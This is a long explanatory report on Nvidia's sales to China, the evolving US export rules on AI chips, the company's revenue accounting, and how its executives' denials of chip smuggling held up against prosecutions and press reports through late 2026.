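# Nvidia's China Sales and Its Denials of Chip Smuggling

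## AI chips, American export rules and the routes to China

Nvidia, based in Santa Clara, California, designs most of the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. Since October 2022 the United States has required a government licence to send the most powerful of them to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 and again that November that there was no evidence of chips reaching China illegally. Nvidia also said China was close behind the United States in AI and opposed bills to tighten the controls. AI developers led by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued the opposite. American prosecutors charged several groups with smuggling Nvidia's products, and in December 2026 Huang told the Senate that smuggling was happening.

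Whether Nvidia's earlier denials were reasonable depends a good deal on who sells the chips to whom, which sales the law prohibited at the time, and how much a seller must know about someone else's smuggling before the seller is also breaking the law.

### How an AI chip reaches its user

An AI chip, or data-centre GPU, carries out a huge number of simple multiplications at once, which is most of the work in training and running a model. American regulators rate chips mainly by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Of the three Nvidia products that come up most in the dispute, the H20, a version weakened for China, scores about 2,400; the H200, an older top chip, about 15,800; and a chip of the current Blackwell generation, about 36,000. Regulators also look at how fast data moves between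 a chip and its memory, and between chips, because a large model runs across many of them.

Nvidia designs its AI chips, and contract factories, mainly in Taiwan, make them. Few customers buy chips individually. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro build several into a server, which can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and sell the servers to data-centre operators or cloud companies. These buyers often rent out the computing time, so the firm that trains a model may be three or four contracts away from Nvidia and in a different country from the servers.

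Nvidia's distance from the final user has limits, though. *No Red Flags*, an analysis by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, cites a Korean press report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro then reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order, and operators with Chinese tenants began trying to sell their chips. If the report is right, Nvidia can stop a sale to which it is not a party. Nvidia also maintains relationships with companies further down the supply chain. Senator Elizabeth Warren, in a letter to Nvidia published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), pointed to its "Partner Network" of approved sellers and to the cloud companies it counts as partners. Nvidia often has no contract with the final user, but that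 is limited evidence of what it could have found out.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations. BIS says it controls AI chips because they could be used for military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction, a reason it repeats in its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

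The first controls came on 7 October 2022 and covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both its processing and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia therefore slowed the links and lawfully sold the resulting products, the A800 and H800, to China. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap by changing the technical limits. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that the new rule also required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. From 17 November 2023, the control therefore applied to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia. Nvidia responded to the new technical limits with the H20, which does far less arithmetic than the H200 but keeps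 fast memory, which helps in running trained models.

In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. Companies were to comply from 15 May, but *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) records that BIS announced the rule's withdrawal on 12 May. American allies and AI companies had both strongly criticized the rule.

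The Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 requirement on Chinese-owned companies abroad into a different part of the regulations, so its withdrawal left exporters unsure whether that requirement still applied. This uncertainty matters to later arguments about who broke the law. BIS confirmed only on 31 May 2026, more than a year later, that the requirement had stayed in force throughout, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The confusion was real, though it is a poor excuse for anyone who shipped to a known Chinese subsidiary in the meantime.

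In April 2025 the American government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export its H20 chip to China, which stopped sales at once. In July Nvidia said officials had assured it that they would grant the licences, and in August it agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

President Donald Trump went further in December 2025 and said that Nvidia could ship the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 per cent going to the United States. The terms are in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January 2026. Until then BIS had started from a presumption that it would refuse such applications. For chips below a TPP of 21,000, and below a limit on memory speed, it would now judge each case on its merits, provided that the exporter certified a long list of things:

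- China's total of a given chip may not exceed half of what American customers have received of the same chip since its launch, measured in processing power.
- The sale must not delay any American order or take factory capacity from chips meant for American users.
- The buyer must not be a military or intelligence user, must describe its physical security, and must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The exporter has to give BIS a list of remote users in or from China and seven other places.
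- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment, in the United States, before it leaves.

The rule does not mention the 25 per cent that the government collects, which comes through a tariff. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the United States raised duties on chips of the same performance at the same time. The easier review applies only to exports from the United States, so a chip made in Taiwan has to enter the country first and is taxed on entry. A Chinese company could now apply for H200s for a data centre in Shanghai and have the application considered on its merits, but an application for the same chips at its subsidiary in Malaysia still faced a presumption of refusal.

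BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it binds at once while the public comments on it. According to the bureau's press release, BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council, not BIS, wrote the rule and directed its release. It made four main changes.

The largest change concerns rented computing. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" compute to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as a TPP of 12 million, at one data centre or across several that work as a unit. That works out to roughly 760 H200s or 330 Blackwell chips, a small installation by 2026 standards. The rule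 also covers data centres that take on Chinese customers after receiving the chips. Operators already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS exempts systems that recommend products or videos to customers because it does not see the same threat in them.

The rule also requires a licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS describes as having a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Previously, a server maker could send Blackwell servers to a Singaporean buyer without a licence, unless the buyer had a Chinese parent or the seller had "knowledge" that the servers would go on to China. Of the two remaining changes, one tightens the checks on factories that make advanced chips for foreign designers,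 and the other formally removes the Diffusion Rule, which BIS stopped defending eighteen months earlier.

### Licensed sales, diversion, remote access and theft

China "getting" American chips, or American AI, can mean any of four different events, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another. People on both sides of the argument talk about them as if they were the same.

A licensed sale is lawful and the government knows about it, so it is not a leak, even if the policy allowing it is foolish. One example is the sale of H200s to an approved Chinese customer under the January 2026 terms.

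In diversion, goods are sold lawfully to a permitted buyer and then passed on to a forbidden country or user. The last step is often smuggling, which means moving the goods across a border illegally. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people linked to Supermicro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to send about $510 million worth of servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China. Warren's letter also lists two earlier cases, one over exports and attempted exports of $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips (the H100 is the H200's predecessor) and the other over shipments through Malaysia and Thailand. In the Supermicro case, the alleged wrongdoing took place one step after Nvidia's own sale, and prosecutors did not charge Nvidia. This is the usual pattern, which is why the law on what a supplier must notice matters so much here.

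A Chinese developer can use chips abroad without diverting them, for example by renting time on servers in Malaysia, sending its data there and getting a trained model back. This was mostly lawful before November 2026, though the legal limits were disputed. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More "High Probability"-Based Enforcement* describes a BIS policy statement of May 2025, under which supplying chips to a data centre could already need a licence if the centre trained models for Chinese parties and the models might serve weapons or military intelligence. The November 2026 rule also makes assertions about the legal status of earlier rentals that Morrison Foerster call "significant but contestable". In an article published after the rule, Nanos and colleagues observe that a Chinese company may still lawfully build a data centre inside the United States and use it from abroad. This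 needs no export licence because the chips stay in the country.

Theft of models or designs involves no sale of chips, so stopping chip smuggling would not prevent it. In 2024 prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, with copying confidential files about its AI chips and the software that runs them while secretly working with Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026. A thief might also take a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Diffusion Rule would have put some weights under export control, but the November 2026 rule removed that category. Trade-secret and computer-crime law covers such thefts.

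These differences affect how to read almost every claim in the dispute. Huang said there was no evidence of diversion. Even extensive proof that Chinese firms were renting Blackwell chips abroad would not contradict that statement, but a single well-documented crate of smuggled chips in Shenzhen would.

### What the law counts as knowledge

BIS can impose a civil penalty on a seller that sells without a required licence, even if the seller meant no harm. Criminal penalties require a wilful violation. But a sale to a server maker in Texas or, before November 2026, to most buyers in Singapore needed no licence. In those cases, the seller's liability for what happened next depends mainly on whether it had "knowledge" of a violation.

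The regulations define "knowledge" of a circumstance to include both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". According to the text quoted by NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a law-school blog, an authority may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of facts. A manager who suspects smuggling and deliberately avoids confirming it can therefore be treated as having known about it.

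The test still depends on what the particular seller was aware of or chose not to learn. BIS once proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard to the definition, which would have covered what a sensible exporter should have realised, but the current wording does not include one. Carelessness is therefore harder to punish under this definition than deliberate ignorance, although in practice the same facts may be evidence of either.

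BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, known as the "Know Your Customer" guidance, explains how exporters should handle red flags, which are unusual facts about a sale that suggest a forbidden user or destination. The passage most useful to Nvidia says that, without a red flag, an exporter may take the customer's word and has no general duty to check it. Once a red flag appears in information that reaches the exporter, it must ask about the end use, the user and the final destination, and weigh the answers. The sale can go ahead if the answers explain the red flag. Otherwise, the exporter should hold back or put the facts before BIS, because proceeding risks a finding that it had knowledge of the forbidden user or destination.

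Two other passages in the BIS guidance make it harder for a large supplier to plead ignorance. Under the first, "Do not self-blind", a company that instructs its sales staff not to discuss destinations is not protected by its resulting ignorance, and BIS would usually treat the policy as an aggravating factor. Under the second, one employee's knowledge can count as the company's, so an executive who says in good faith that the company has seen nothing may be wrong in law because of an email to a regional sales manager.

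The published red flags include a customer who has little business background, turns down routine installation, or offers cash where financing would be normal, and a freight forwarder listed as the final destination. A request to service or upgrade a controlled item whose licence history is uncertain is also a red flag, so the exporter's duty continues after the sale. In May 2025 BIS added signs specific to AI chips. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* lists sudden jumps in orders, residential addresses and data centres without adequate infrastructure, and Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* adds buyers who give no address for installation. BIS also asked exporters to look harder at data centres big enough to run more than 10 megawatts of servers with these chips.

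Enforcement was moving in the same direction. NYU Compliance & Enforcement's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) describes a BIS settlement based on what the exporter had "reason to know" and presents it as an escalation from cases based on actual knowledge.

A company that says it has "no evidence of diversion" may lack proof that any particular chip reached China, but it still has knowledge in the legal sense if it was aware that diversion was highly probable and ignored it. Warren's letter applies this argument to Nvidia, citing the indictments and press reports as the abnormal circumstances that called for inquiry. A fair reply is that the guidance refers to red flags in a transaction, and a newspaper report that chips are leaking somewhere in Southeast Asia does not identify which customers a supplier should refuse. Whether Nvidia had knowledge therefore depends largely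 on whether the warning signs concerned a named buyer, and on who at Nvidia saw them. This is why so much of the later argument is about a single customer, the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed.

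## What China was worth to Nvidia and other chipmakers

Nvidia sold more to China in its 2025 fiscal year, two years into the export controls, than in any year before they began. But China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from about a quarter before the controls to 9 per cent by fiscal 2026, because sales elsewhere grew much faster. Total revenue rose eightfold between fiscal 2022 and fiscal 2026, mostly because of American demand for AI chips.

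These percentages depend on how Nvidia defines a Chinese sale. The company changed its definition halfway through the dispute, and the new one gives much larger numbers.

### How Nvidia assigns a sale to a country

Nvidia defines its customers as the companies that buy from it directly, such as server makers, distributors and large cloud companies. Until the autumn of 2025, it assigned each sale to the country of the buyer's billing address. It then switched to the country of the buyer's headquarters and recalculated its figures back to fiscal 2024, according to a note in its annual report, reproduced in edgar.tools' *Segment Information*. In the note, Nvidia warns that the end customer and the place of delivery may both be somewhere else.

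Suppose the Singapore office of a Chinese internet company orders equipment from Nvidia for a data centre in Malaysia. The sale is Singaporean by billing address, Chinese by the customer's headquarters and Malaysian by shipping destination. If the company instead buys finished servers from a Taiwanese manufacturer, Nvidia counts its sale as Taiwanese under its current method. Customers with headquarters in Taiwan accounted for 28 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July 2026, and much of that surely came from hardware they were building for cloud companies in other countries.

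The table gives both measures, in billions of dollars, where Nvidia has published both. Nvidia's financial year ends on the last Sunday in January, so fiscal 2026 is roughly calendar year 2025. "China" includes Hong Kong.

| Period | Total revenue | China, by billing address | China, by headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2022 | 26.9 | 7.11 (26%) | – |
| Fiscal 2023 | 27.0 | 5.79 (21%) | – |
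| Fiscal 2024 | 60.9 | 10.31 (17%) | 12.33 (20%) |
| Fiscal 2025 | 130.5 | 17.11 (13%) | 25.05 (19%) |
| Fiscal 2026 | 215.9 | – | 19.68 (9%) |
| Quarter to April 2025 | 44.1 | 5.52 (13%) | 9.66 (22%) |
| Quarter to July 2025 | 46.7 | 2.77 (6%) | 3.99 (9%) |
| Half-year to January 2026 | 125.1 | – | 6.03 (5%) |
| Quarter to April 2026 | 81.6 | – | 4.55 (6%) |
| Quarter to July 2026 | 96.2 | – | 7.88 (8%) |
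| Quarter to October 2026 | 115.8 | – | 2.4 (2%), licensed AI chips only |

The last row covers much less than the others, which include everything Nvidia sells, such as graphics cards for gamers. Gaming was still Nvidia's largest business in fiscal 2022, so the 26 per cent for that year overstates how much it depended on selling AI chips to China at the time.

Singapore caused the most confusion under the old method. Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region* lists $23.7 billion of fiscal 2025 revenue under Singapore, which is 18 per cent of the total and more than Nvidia billed to China. Singapore has many data centres but limited land and power for new ones, so it seemed unlikely to house so many chips, and some commentators took the figure as a sign of smuggling. Nvidia replied in its annual report that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoices and that shipments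 there made up less than 2 per cent of its revenue.

The change of method mostly supports Nvidia on this point. When Nvidia sorted the same year's sales by headquarters, the American total rose from $61.3 billion to $77.5 billion, so American companies had probably placed most of the orders billed to Singapore. The Chinese total also rose, by $7.9 billion, which means that companies headquartered in China had been billed for at least that much at addresses outside the country. This is not evidence of smuggling, since Nvidia could lawfully sell the H20 to Chinese buyers throughout fiscal 2025 and companies can have their invoices sent wherever they like. But the figures published at the time attributed only 13 per cent of Nvidia's revenue to China, while Chinese companies were providing 19 per cent.

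Tables that mix the two methods can get the direction of change wrong. Stock Analysis' *NVIDIA Revenue by Geography* (2026) lists Chinese revenue of $17.1 billion for the year to January 2025 and $19.7 billion for the year to January 2026, an apparent rise of 15 per cent in the year the United States stopped H20 sales. Chinese revenue fell by 21 per cent when measured by headquarters in both years.

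### What Chinese customers still buy

Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to April 2026 reports $4.55 billion in revenue from customers headquartered in China, but no shipments of Hopper data-centre products to China. (Hopper is the chip generation before Blackwell and includes the H20 and H200.) For the following quarter, Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026) reports $7.88 billion from customers headquartered in China, while Hopper shipments to China made up less than 1 per cent of data-centre revenue, or under $0.9 billion. At least $7 billion of that quarter's revenue from Chinese customers therefore came from something other than Hopper shipments to China.

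Some of this revenue must have come from graphics cards, workstations and components for cars and robots, which Nvidia groups as "edge computing". But Nvidia's worldwide edge-computing revenue was only $7.2 billion that quarter, and Chinese companies almost certainly did not account for nearly all of it. The rest probably included some data-centre equipment, possibly networking gear or hardware that a Chinese-owned manufacturer buys and builds into machines for customers elsewhere. Nvidia does not publish a breakdown that would confirm this.

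This limits what either side can prove from Nvidia's accounts. A fall in licensed chip sales does not mean that Nvidia has stopped earning money from Chinese companies, and the $7.88 billion is not a measure of AI chips in China. Smuggled chips would mostly not appear under China, because Nvidia would record them under the server maker or distributor that first bought them. A short seller has tried to estimate this hidden Chinese revenue.

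### The cost of the H20 restriction

In April 2025, the new licence requirement stopped Nvidia's H20 sales to China. Nvidia had already shipped $4.6 billion of Hopper products there that quarter, about a tenth of its revenue. In its May results, it said the requirement had prevented it from shipping another $2.5 billion that quarter, and that it expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 sales the next quarter.

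Those amounts imply that Chinese demand for one weakened chip was $7 billion to $8 billion a quarter, or roughly $30 billion a year. The estimate comes from Nvidia, and some of the demand may have come from buyers stocking up before a ban they expected. But Nvidia did make $4.6 billion of the sales, which makes the rest plausible.

Nvidia also took a $4.5 billion charge for H20s it could no longer sell and materials it had already promised to buy. Customers who could buy better chips had little reason to want the weakened H20. The charge was smaller than the up to $5.5 billion Nvidia had warned of in April because it reused some of the materials. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of the goods, was 60.5 per cent that quarter, compared with 74.9 per cent a year later.

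Nvidia sold no H20s to China in the next quarter. Fortune (2025) reports that it gained $180 million from selling some of its H20 stock outside China, a small part of what it had written off. Losing most of its Chinese AI-chip business cost Nvidia billions of dollars, but the company kept growing. Total revenue rose that quarter from $44.1 billion to $46.7 billion, and net income from $18.8 billion to $26.4 billion.

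One reason is that Nvidia was short of chips. In its summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call, VectorShift lists memory, manufacturing capacity, power and financing as constraints, and notes that cloud companies had sold out of computing time. A seller in that position loses less from a closed market than its revenue there suggests, because it can use some of the same factory capacity to supply other customers. This applies more to future production than to finished stock. Nvidia had to write off H20s during a boom in demand for AI chips, and some H200s a year later.

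### Huang's $50 billion

Huang has valued the Chinese market well above anything Nvidia has earned there. In May 2025 he told CNBC that China's AI market would reach about $50 billion in two or three years. On the August earnings call, he estimated Nvidia's own opportunity in China at $50 billion for that year alone, provided it could offer competitive products, and expected it to grow by about 50 per cent a year. VectorShift's summary of the November call also gives $50 billion a year.

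Nvidia's best full year in China was fiscal 2025, when its revenue there from all products was $25 billion. An opportunity of $50 billion would be double that, and about 12 per cent of the roughly $424 billion in revenue that Nvidia is on course for in fiscal 2027 if it meets its latest forecast. If the opportunity grew for a year at the rate Huang suggested, the share would be nearer 18 per cent.

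Demand for the H20 in early 2025 gives the figure some support, but it depends on two permissions that Nvidia did not have. The United States would have to allow the sale of chips good enough to compete, which in practice means Blackwell or something close to it, and Beijing would have to let Chinese companies buy them on that scale. The figure is better read as an estimate of what China might spend if neither government restricted the trade than as revenue that Washington took from Nvidia.

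### Beijing's part in the fall

American policy explains almost all of the loss between April and July 2025. After that, China accounts for more of it. Washington began granting licences to sell the H20 to approved buyers that summer, but sales did not recover. H20 sales had reached $4.6 billion in part of one earlier quarter. VectorShift puts them at about $50 million for the quarter to October 2025 and reports that large orders never arrived, which Nvidia blamed on geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition.

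In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China.

The H200 followed the same course in 2026. In February the American government began granting licences to sell small quantities to specific customers. By late April Nvidia had earned nothing from these licences and did not know whether China would allow any imports. In its August filing, Nvidia explicitly said that the Chinese government had restricted the sales and that it had been unable to sell everything it had licences for. It took another charge, of $0.4 billion, for surplus H200s and related purchase commitments.

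Beijing, more than Washington, appears to have kept licensed sales low from the autumn of 2025 to the summer of 2026. But Beijing was turning down chips that Washington had chosen for being weaker or older. Nobody has tested whether it would also refuse Blackwell. Chinese officials might discourage the H20 to protect domestic chipmakers or to press for better chips, and the sales figures would be the same either way.

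Chinese demand had not disappeared. *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026), an article in the Chinese business publication Caixin, mentions that the American official Jeffrey Kessler said in mid-July that H200 deliveries had begun in very small numbers. Deliveries became large in the following quarter.

### The $2.4 billion quarter and the halt

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. Nvidia's results give total revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter, so these sales were 2.1 per cent of the total and 2.2 per cent of data-centre revenue. In August 2023 Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, put China's historical share of data-centre revenue at 20 to 25 per cent. Her range included networking equipment and the new figure does not, but the difference is far too large for networking to explain.

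The $2.4 billion is a little under a fifth of the $12.5 billion a quarter that Huang's estimate of a $50 billion market implies. It was also less profitable than most of Nvidia's revenue, because the company was paying all of the 25 per cent tariff on licensed H200s, as it reported in August.

On 17 November Kress told analysts that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. Kress was interim chief executive because Huang had resigned the week before; the board reinstated Huang on 23 November. Kress did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune.

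Several explanations are possible. Caixin saw a more cautious attitude toward China among the new management. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) describes closer scrutiny of the company's China sales after the reports about Huang that preceded the resignation. In the Bloomberg story carried by Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, spoke of national security "making major changes in our marketplace". Beijing may also have stopped approving purchases, as it had before. Without an explanation from Nvidia, we can't tell which of these is right, and more than one may be.

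The forecast is weaker evidence of a change than some of the coverage implied. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026) records that Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion in the quarter to January 2027 and assumes no data-centre computing revenue from China. But Nvidia (2026) made the same assumption in August, when it forecast $108 billion for the quarter in which it then made the $2.4 billion of sales to China. Nvidia normally left China out of its forecasts by then, and only the statement that shipments had ended was new in November.

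Licensed sales to China now matter little to Nvidia's results. The forecast it gave investors has a margin of 3 per cent, or $3.9 billion, either way, so Nvidia could repeat or lose all of the previous quarter's licensed Chinese sales and still land within that range.

### AMD and Intel

The April 2025 licence requirement also applied to the MI308, a weakened chip for China made by AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in AI chips. AMD took a charge of about $800 million in the quarter from April to June, roughly 10 per cent of its revenue for the period. Nvidia's H20 charge was larger, but was also about 10 per cent of a quarter's revenue. AMD expected to lose about $1.5 billion of sales in 2025, which was about 4 per cent of its eventual revenue that year.

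The 15 per cent arrangement of August 2025 covered AMD as well as Nvidia. In December, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said the company had licences for some MI308 chips and was prepared to pay the 15 per cent. AMD sold about $390 million of the chips to China in the last quarter of 2025, nearly 4 per cent of its revenue, and reversed about $360 million of the earlier charge. It forecast only about $100 million of MI308 sales for the next quarter.

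AMD therefore sold several times as much under licence in late 2025 as Nvidia did with the H20, despite being a far smaller seller of AI chips. This suggests that Beijing did not simply shut out American chips. Chinese regulators had singled out Nvidia's products by name, and buyers may have thought AMD's MI308 would attract less attention. But the sales were small enough that one or two customers could account for them.

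AMD's total sales to China are much larger than its AI-chip sales there. It billed about $6.2 billion to China in 2024, or 24 per cent of its revenue, much of it for ordinary processors. Intel billed an even larger share of its 2024 revenue to China, 29 per cent, but it sells mainly processors for personal computers and conventional servers, which the AI-chip rules largely do not cover. Among the large American chipmakers, only Nvidia had tens of billions of dollars a year in revenue that might depend on which AI chips Washington restricted.

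## Nvidia's case against the smuggling claims and the controls

In 2025 and 2026 Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, made four arguments against tighter controls. They said that nobody had shown AI chips leaking to China in significant amounts, and that China was so close to the United States in AI that the controls had plainly failed to hold it back. They also said that the controls were handing the Chinese market to Huawei, the Chinese electronics company that makes the best-known rival chips, and that the Chinese military would not depend on American hardware anyway. If all four are right, tighter controls would make the United States lose a large market and gain very little security. But each argument has its own premises, and some of these are hard to reconcile.

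### Denials of diversion

Huang made the best-known denial in Taipei on 17 May 2025, days after the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule. "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," he told Bloomberg, as Droulers reported in *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China* (2025). He argued that a Grace Blackwell system, at nearly two tons, is too heavy to carry off in a backpack, and that Nvidia's customers know the rules and "monitor themselves very carefully" because they want to keep buying.

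Both reasons have some merit. The two-ton system is a rack with up to 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors. It costs millions of dollars and needs liquid cooling and a lot of power, so few buildings can run one. A data-centre operator that lost its supply of Nvidia chips in 2025, when demand exceeded production, might also have lost its business, so an illegal resale would have had to pay very well to be worth the risk.

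But neither reason covers the whole trade. As Serrano notes in *Jensen Huang's Denials About Nvidia Chip Smuggling Come Back to Haunt Him* (2026), the rack's weight has no bearing on individual chips or smaller servers, and Nvidia's partners also sell eight-chip servers that fit on a pallet. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says 'There's no evidence'* (2025) took Huang to be talking about Grace Blackwell in particular. He may well have been right about that, since the racks had been shipping in volume for only a few months, but he said "any AI chip". Self-monitoring depends on a customer wanting more chips next year, and a shell company set up for a single resale has no future supply to protect.

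By then there was also public evidence of smuggling. Gregory Allen, a technology-policy analyst, told a House committee that journalists at The Information had interviewed members of eight H100 smuggling networks in mid-2024. Each network gave them evidence of completed deals worth more than $100 million. Allen also described smugglers who learned of a coming inspection and copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines. In March 2025 Singapore's law minister described an investigation into whether Dell and Supermicro servers sent to Malaysia contained barred Nvidia chips, and whether the servers had then gone elsewhere. Police had arrested several people and accused them of lying to suppliers about who would really use the servers. In the National Review column *All the Claims from Jensen Huang and Nvidia That Don't Add Up*, Geraghty (2026) sets that investigation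 beside Huang's denial two months later.

Huang could reasonably have said that interviews with smugglers and an unfinished investigation do not prove anything, but that is a weaker claim than "no evidence". The Supermicro indictment, which Geraghty quotes, dates $510 million of alleged shipments to between late April and mid-May 2025, the weeks just before Huang spoke. Prosecutors did not bring the charges until ten months later, and nothing in them shows that Huang knew of the alleged shipments.

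Nvidia's main public statements on smuggling from then until October 2026 run as follows:

- May 2025: a spokesperson dismissed smuggling stories that Anthropic had cited as "tall tales", as Fortune reported.
- 17 May 2025: Huang told Bloomberg that there was no evidence of diversion.
- July 2025: the Financial Times reported that smugglers had moved $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia replied that building data centres from smuggled products was a losing proposition, both technically and economically, and that it serviced only authorised products.
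- 20 November 2025: Huang repeated the denial to Bloomberg. Warren's letter, which the Senate Banking Committee published, cites the video under the title "Nvidia CEO Huang Says There's No Diversion of Chips Overseas". On the same day the Justice Department announced the arrests in the Malaysia and Thailand case.
- December 2025: Nvidia called a report that DeepSeek was using smuggled chips "far-fetched".
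- May 2026: Huang publicly urged Supermicro to tighten its export compliance, according to Techstrong IT (2026), days after Taiwanese prosecutors opened the island's first criminal case over AI-chip smuggling.
- 24 June 2026: Huang told shareholders that data centres built from smuggled products were a dead end because Nvidia would not support or repair them.

In May 2025 Huang was saying that there was no sign of smuggling. By June 2026 he was saying that smuggling did not pay, which makes little sense unless some people were attempting it. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang finally admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, later described Huang's position as an argument that smuggling was "fake news". Nvidia's own statements were mostly more careful. Huang had already retreated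 from part of his original claim when he conceded in Congress in December 2026 that smuggling was happening.

Nvidia's strongest argument on smuggling is that smuggled chips come without service and support. Large training runs use thousands of chips for weeks, and some of the chips fail. An owner who can't return faulty parts or call the manufacturer's engineers will get less out of the same hardware. The Next Web's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (2026) quotes Huang saying that these data centres "require trusted hardware, software, networking, and continuing support".

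In July 2025 Reuters journalists found about a dozen small firms in Shenzhen that repaired banned Nvidia chips, including one that repaired up to 500 a month. The Next Web puts the grey-market price of a server with Nvidia's B300 chips in China at about $1 million in mid-2026, nearly double the American list price. Buyers would be unlikely to pay that much for machines they expected to stand idle. But the high price also suggests that enforcement was making smuggled servers scarce, which lends some support to Nvidia's milder claim that the trade was marginal.

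A single proven shipment is enough to refute the claim that smuggling is unproven, and there was one by 8 December 2025, when the Justice Department disclosed that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in the $160 million case listed in Warren's letter. Refuting the claim that smuggling is marginal requires an estimate of how many restricted chips got through, compared with all the compute China had.

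The denials may also have helped Nvidia obtain licences. In March 2026 Warren and the Republican senator Jim Banks asked the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to investigate whether Huang's remarks had misled officials into granting licences, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026). Nvidia was seeking those licences when Huang spoke. American officials are unlikely to have relied on a comment to reporters to learn about smuggling, since they had intelligence agencies and could read about Singapore's investigation in the press. But a denial from the head of the company gave political cover to anyone who wanted to approve the sales.

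### The DeepSeek report

On 10 December 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company that became famous early that year for R1, was using several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips to develop its next model. The reporters relied on six unnamed sources.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports* sets out the method those people described. Shell companies bought enough servers to fill a data centre in Southeast Asia and installed them to the manufacturer's specifications. Contractors for the server makers inspected the site and confirmed that it complied with the export rules. After they left, smugglers dismantled the data centre rack by rack and moved the servers into China. They preferred eight-chip servers to the two-ton rack because the smaller machines are easier to carry. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly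 using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* adds that they are also easier to maintain.

The two summaries differ on how the goods crossed the border. Tom's Hardware mentions suitcases, while The Decoder describes dealers taking dismantled hardware through customs under false pretences. A complete eight-chip server weighs well over 100 kilograms, so suitcases could only have held parts of one.

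Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it had not "seen any substantiation or received tips" of "phantom datacenters" built to deceive the company and its partners and then moved elsewhere. It added, "While such smuggling seems far-fetched, we pursue any tip we receive." Nvidia was denying that it had evidence or tips about one method of smuggling, and it did not say in the statement whether DeepSeek had Blackwell chips.

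If the six people were right, the scheme got around both reasons Huang had given in May. The smugglers avoided the heavy rack, and the customer passed an inspection. An inspection at installation shows only where the chips are that day, which is one reason the software Nvidia was then developing to locate Blackwell chips matters. According to The Decoder, the software could make smuggled hardware much harder to use in China if enough customers adopted it.

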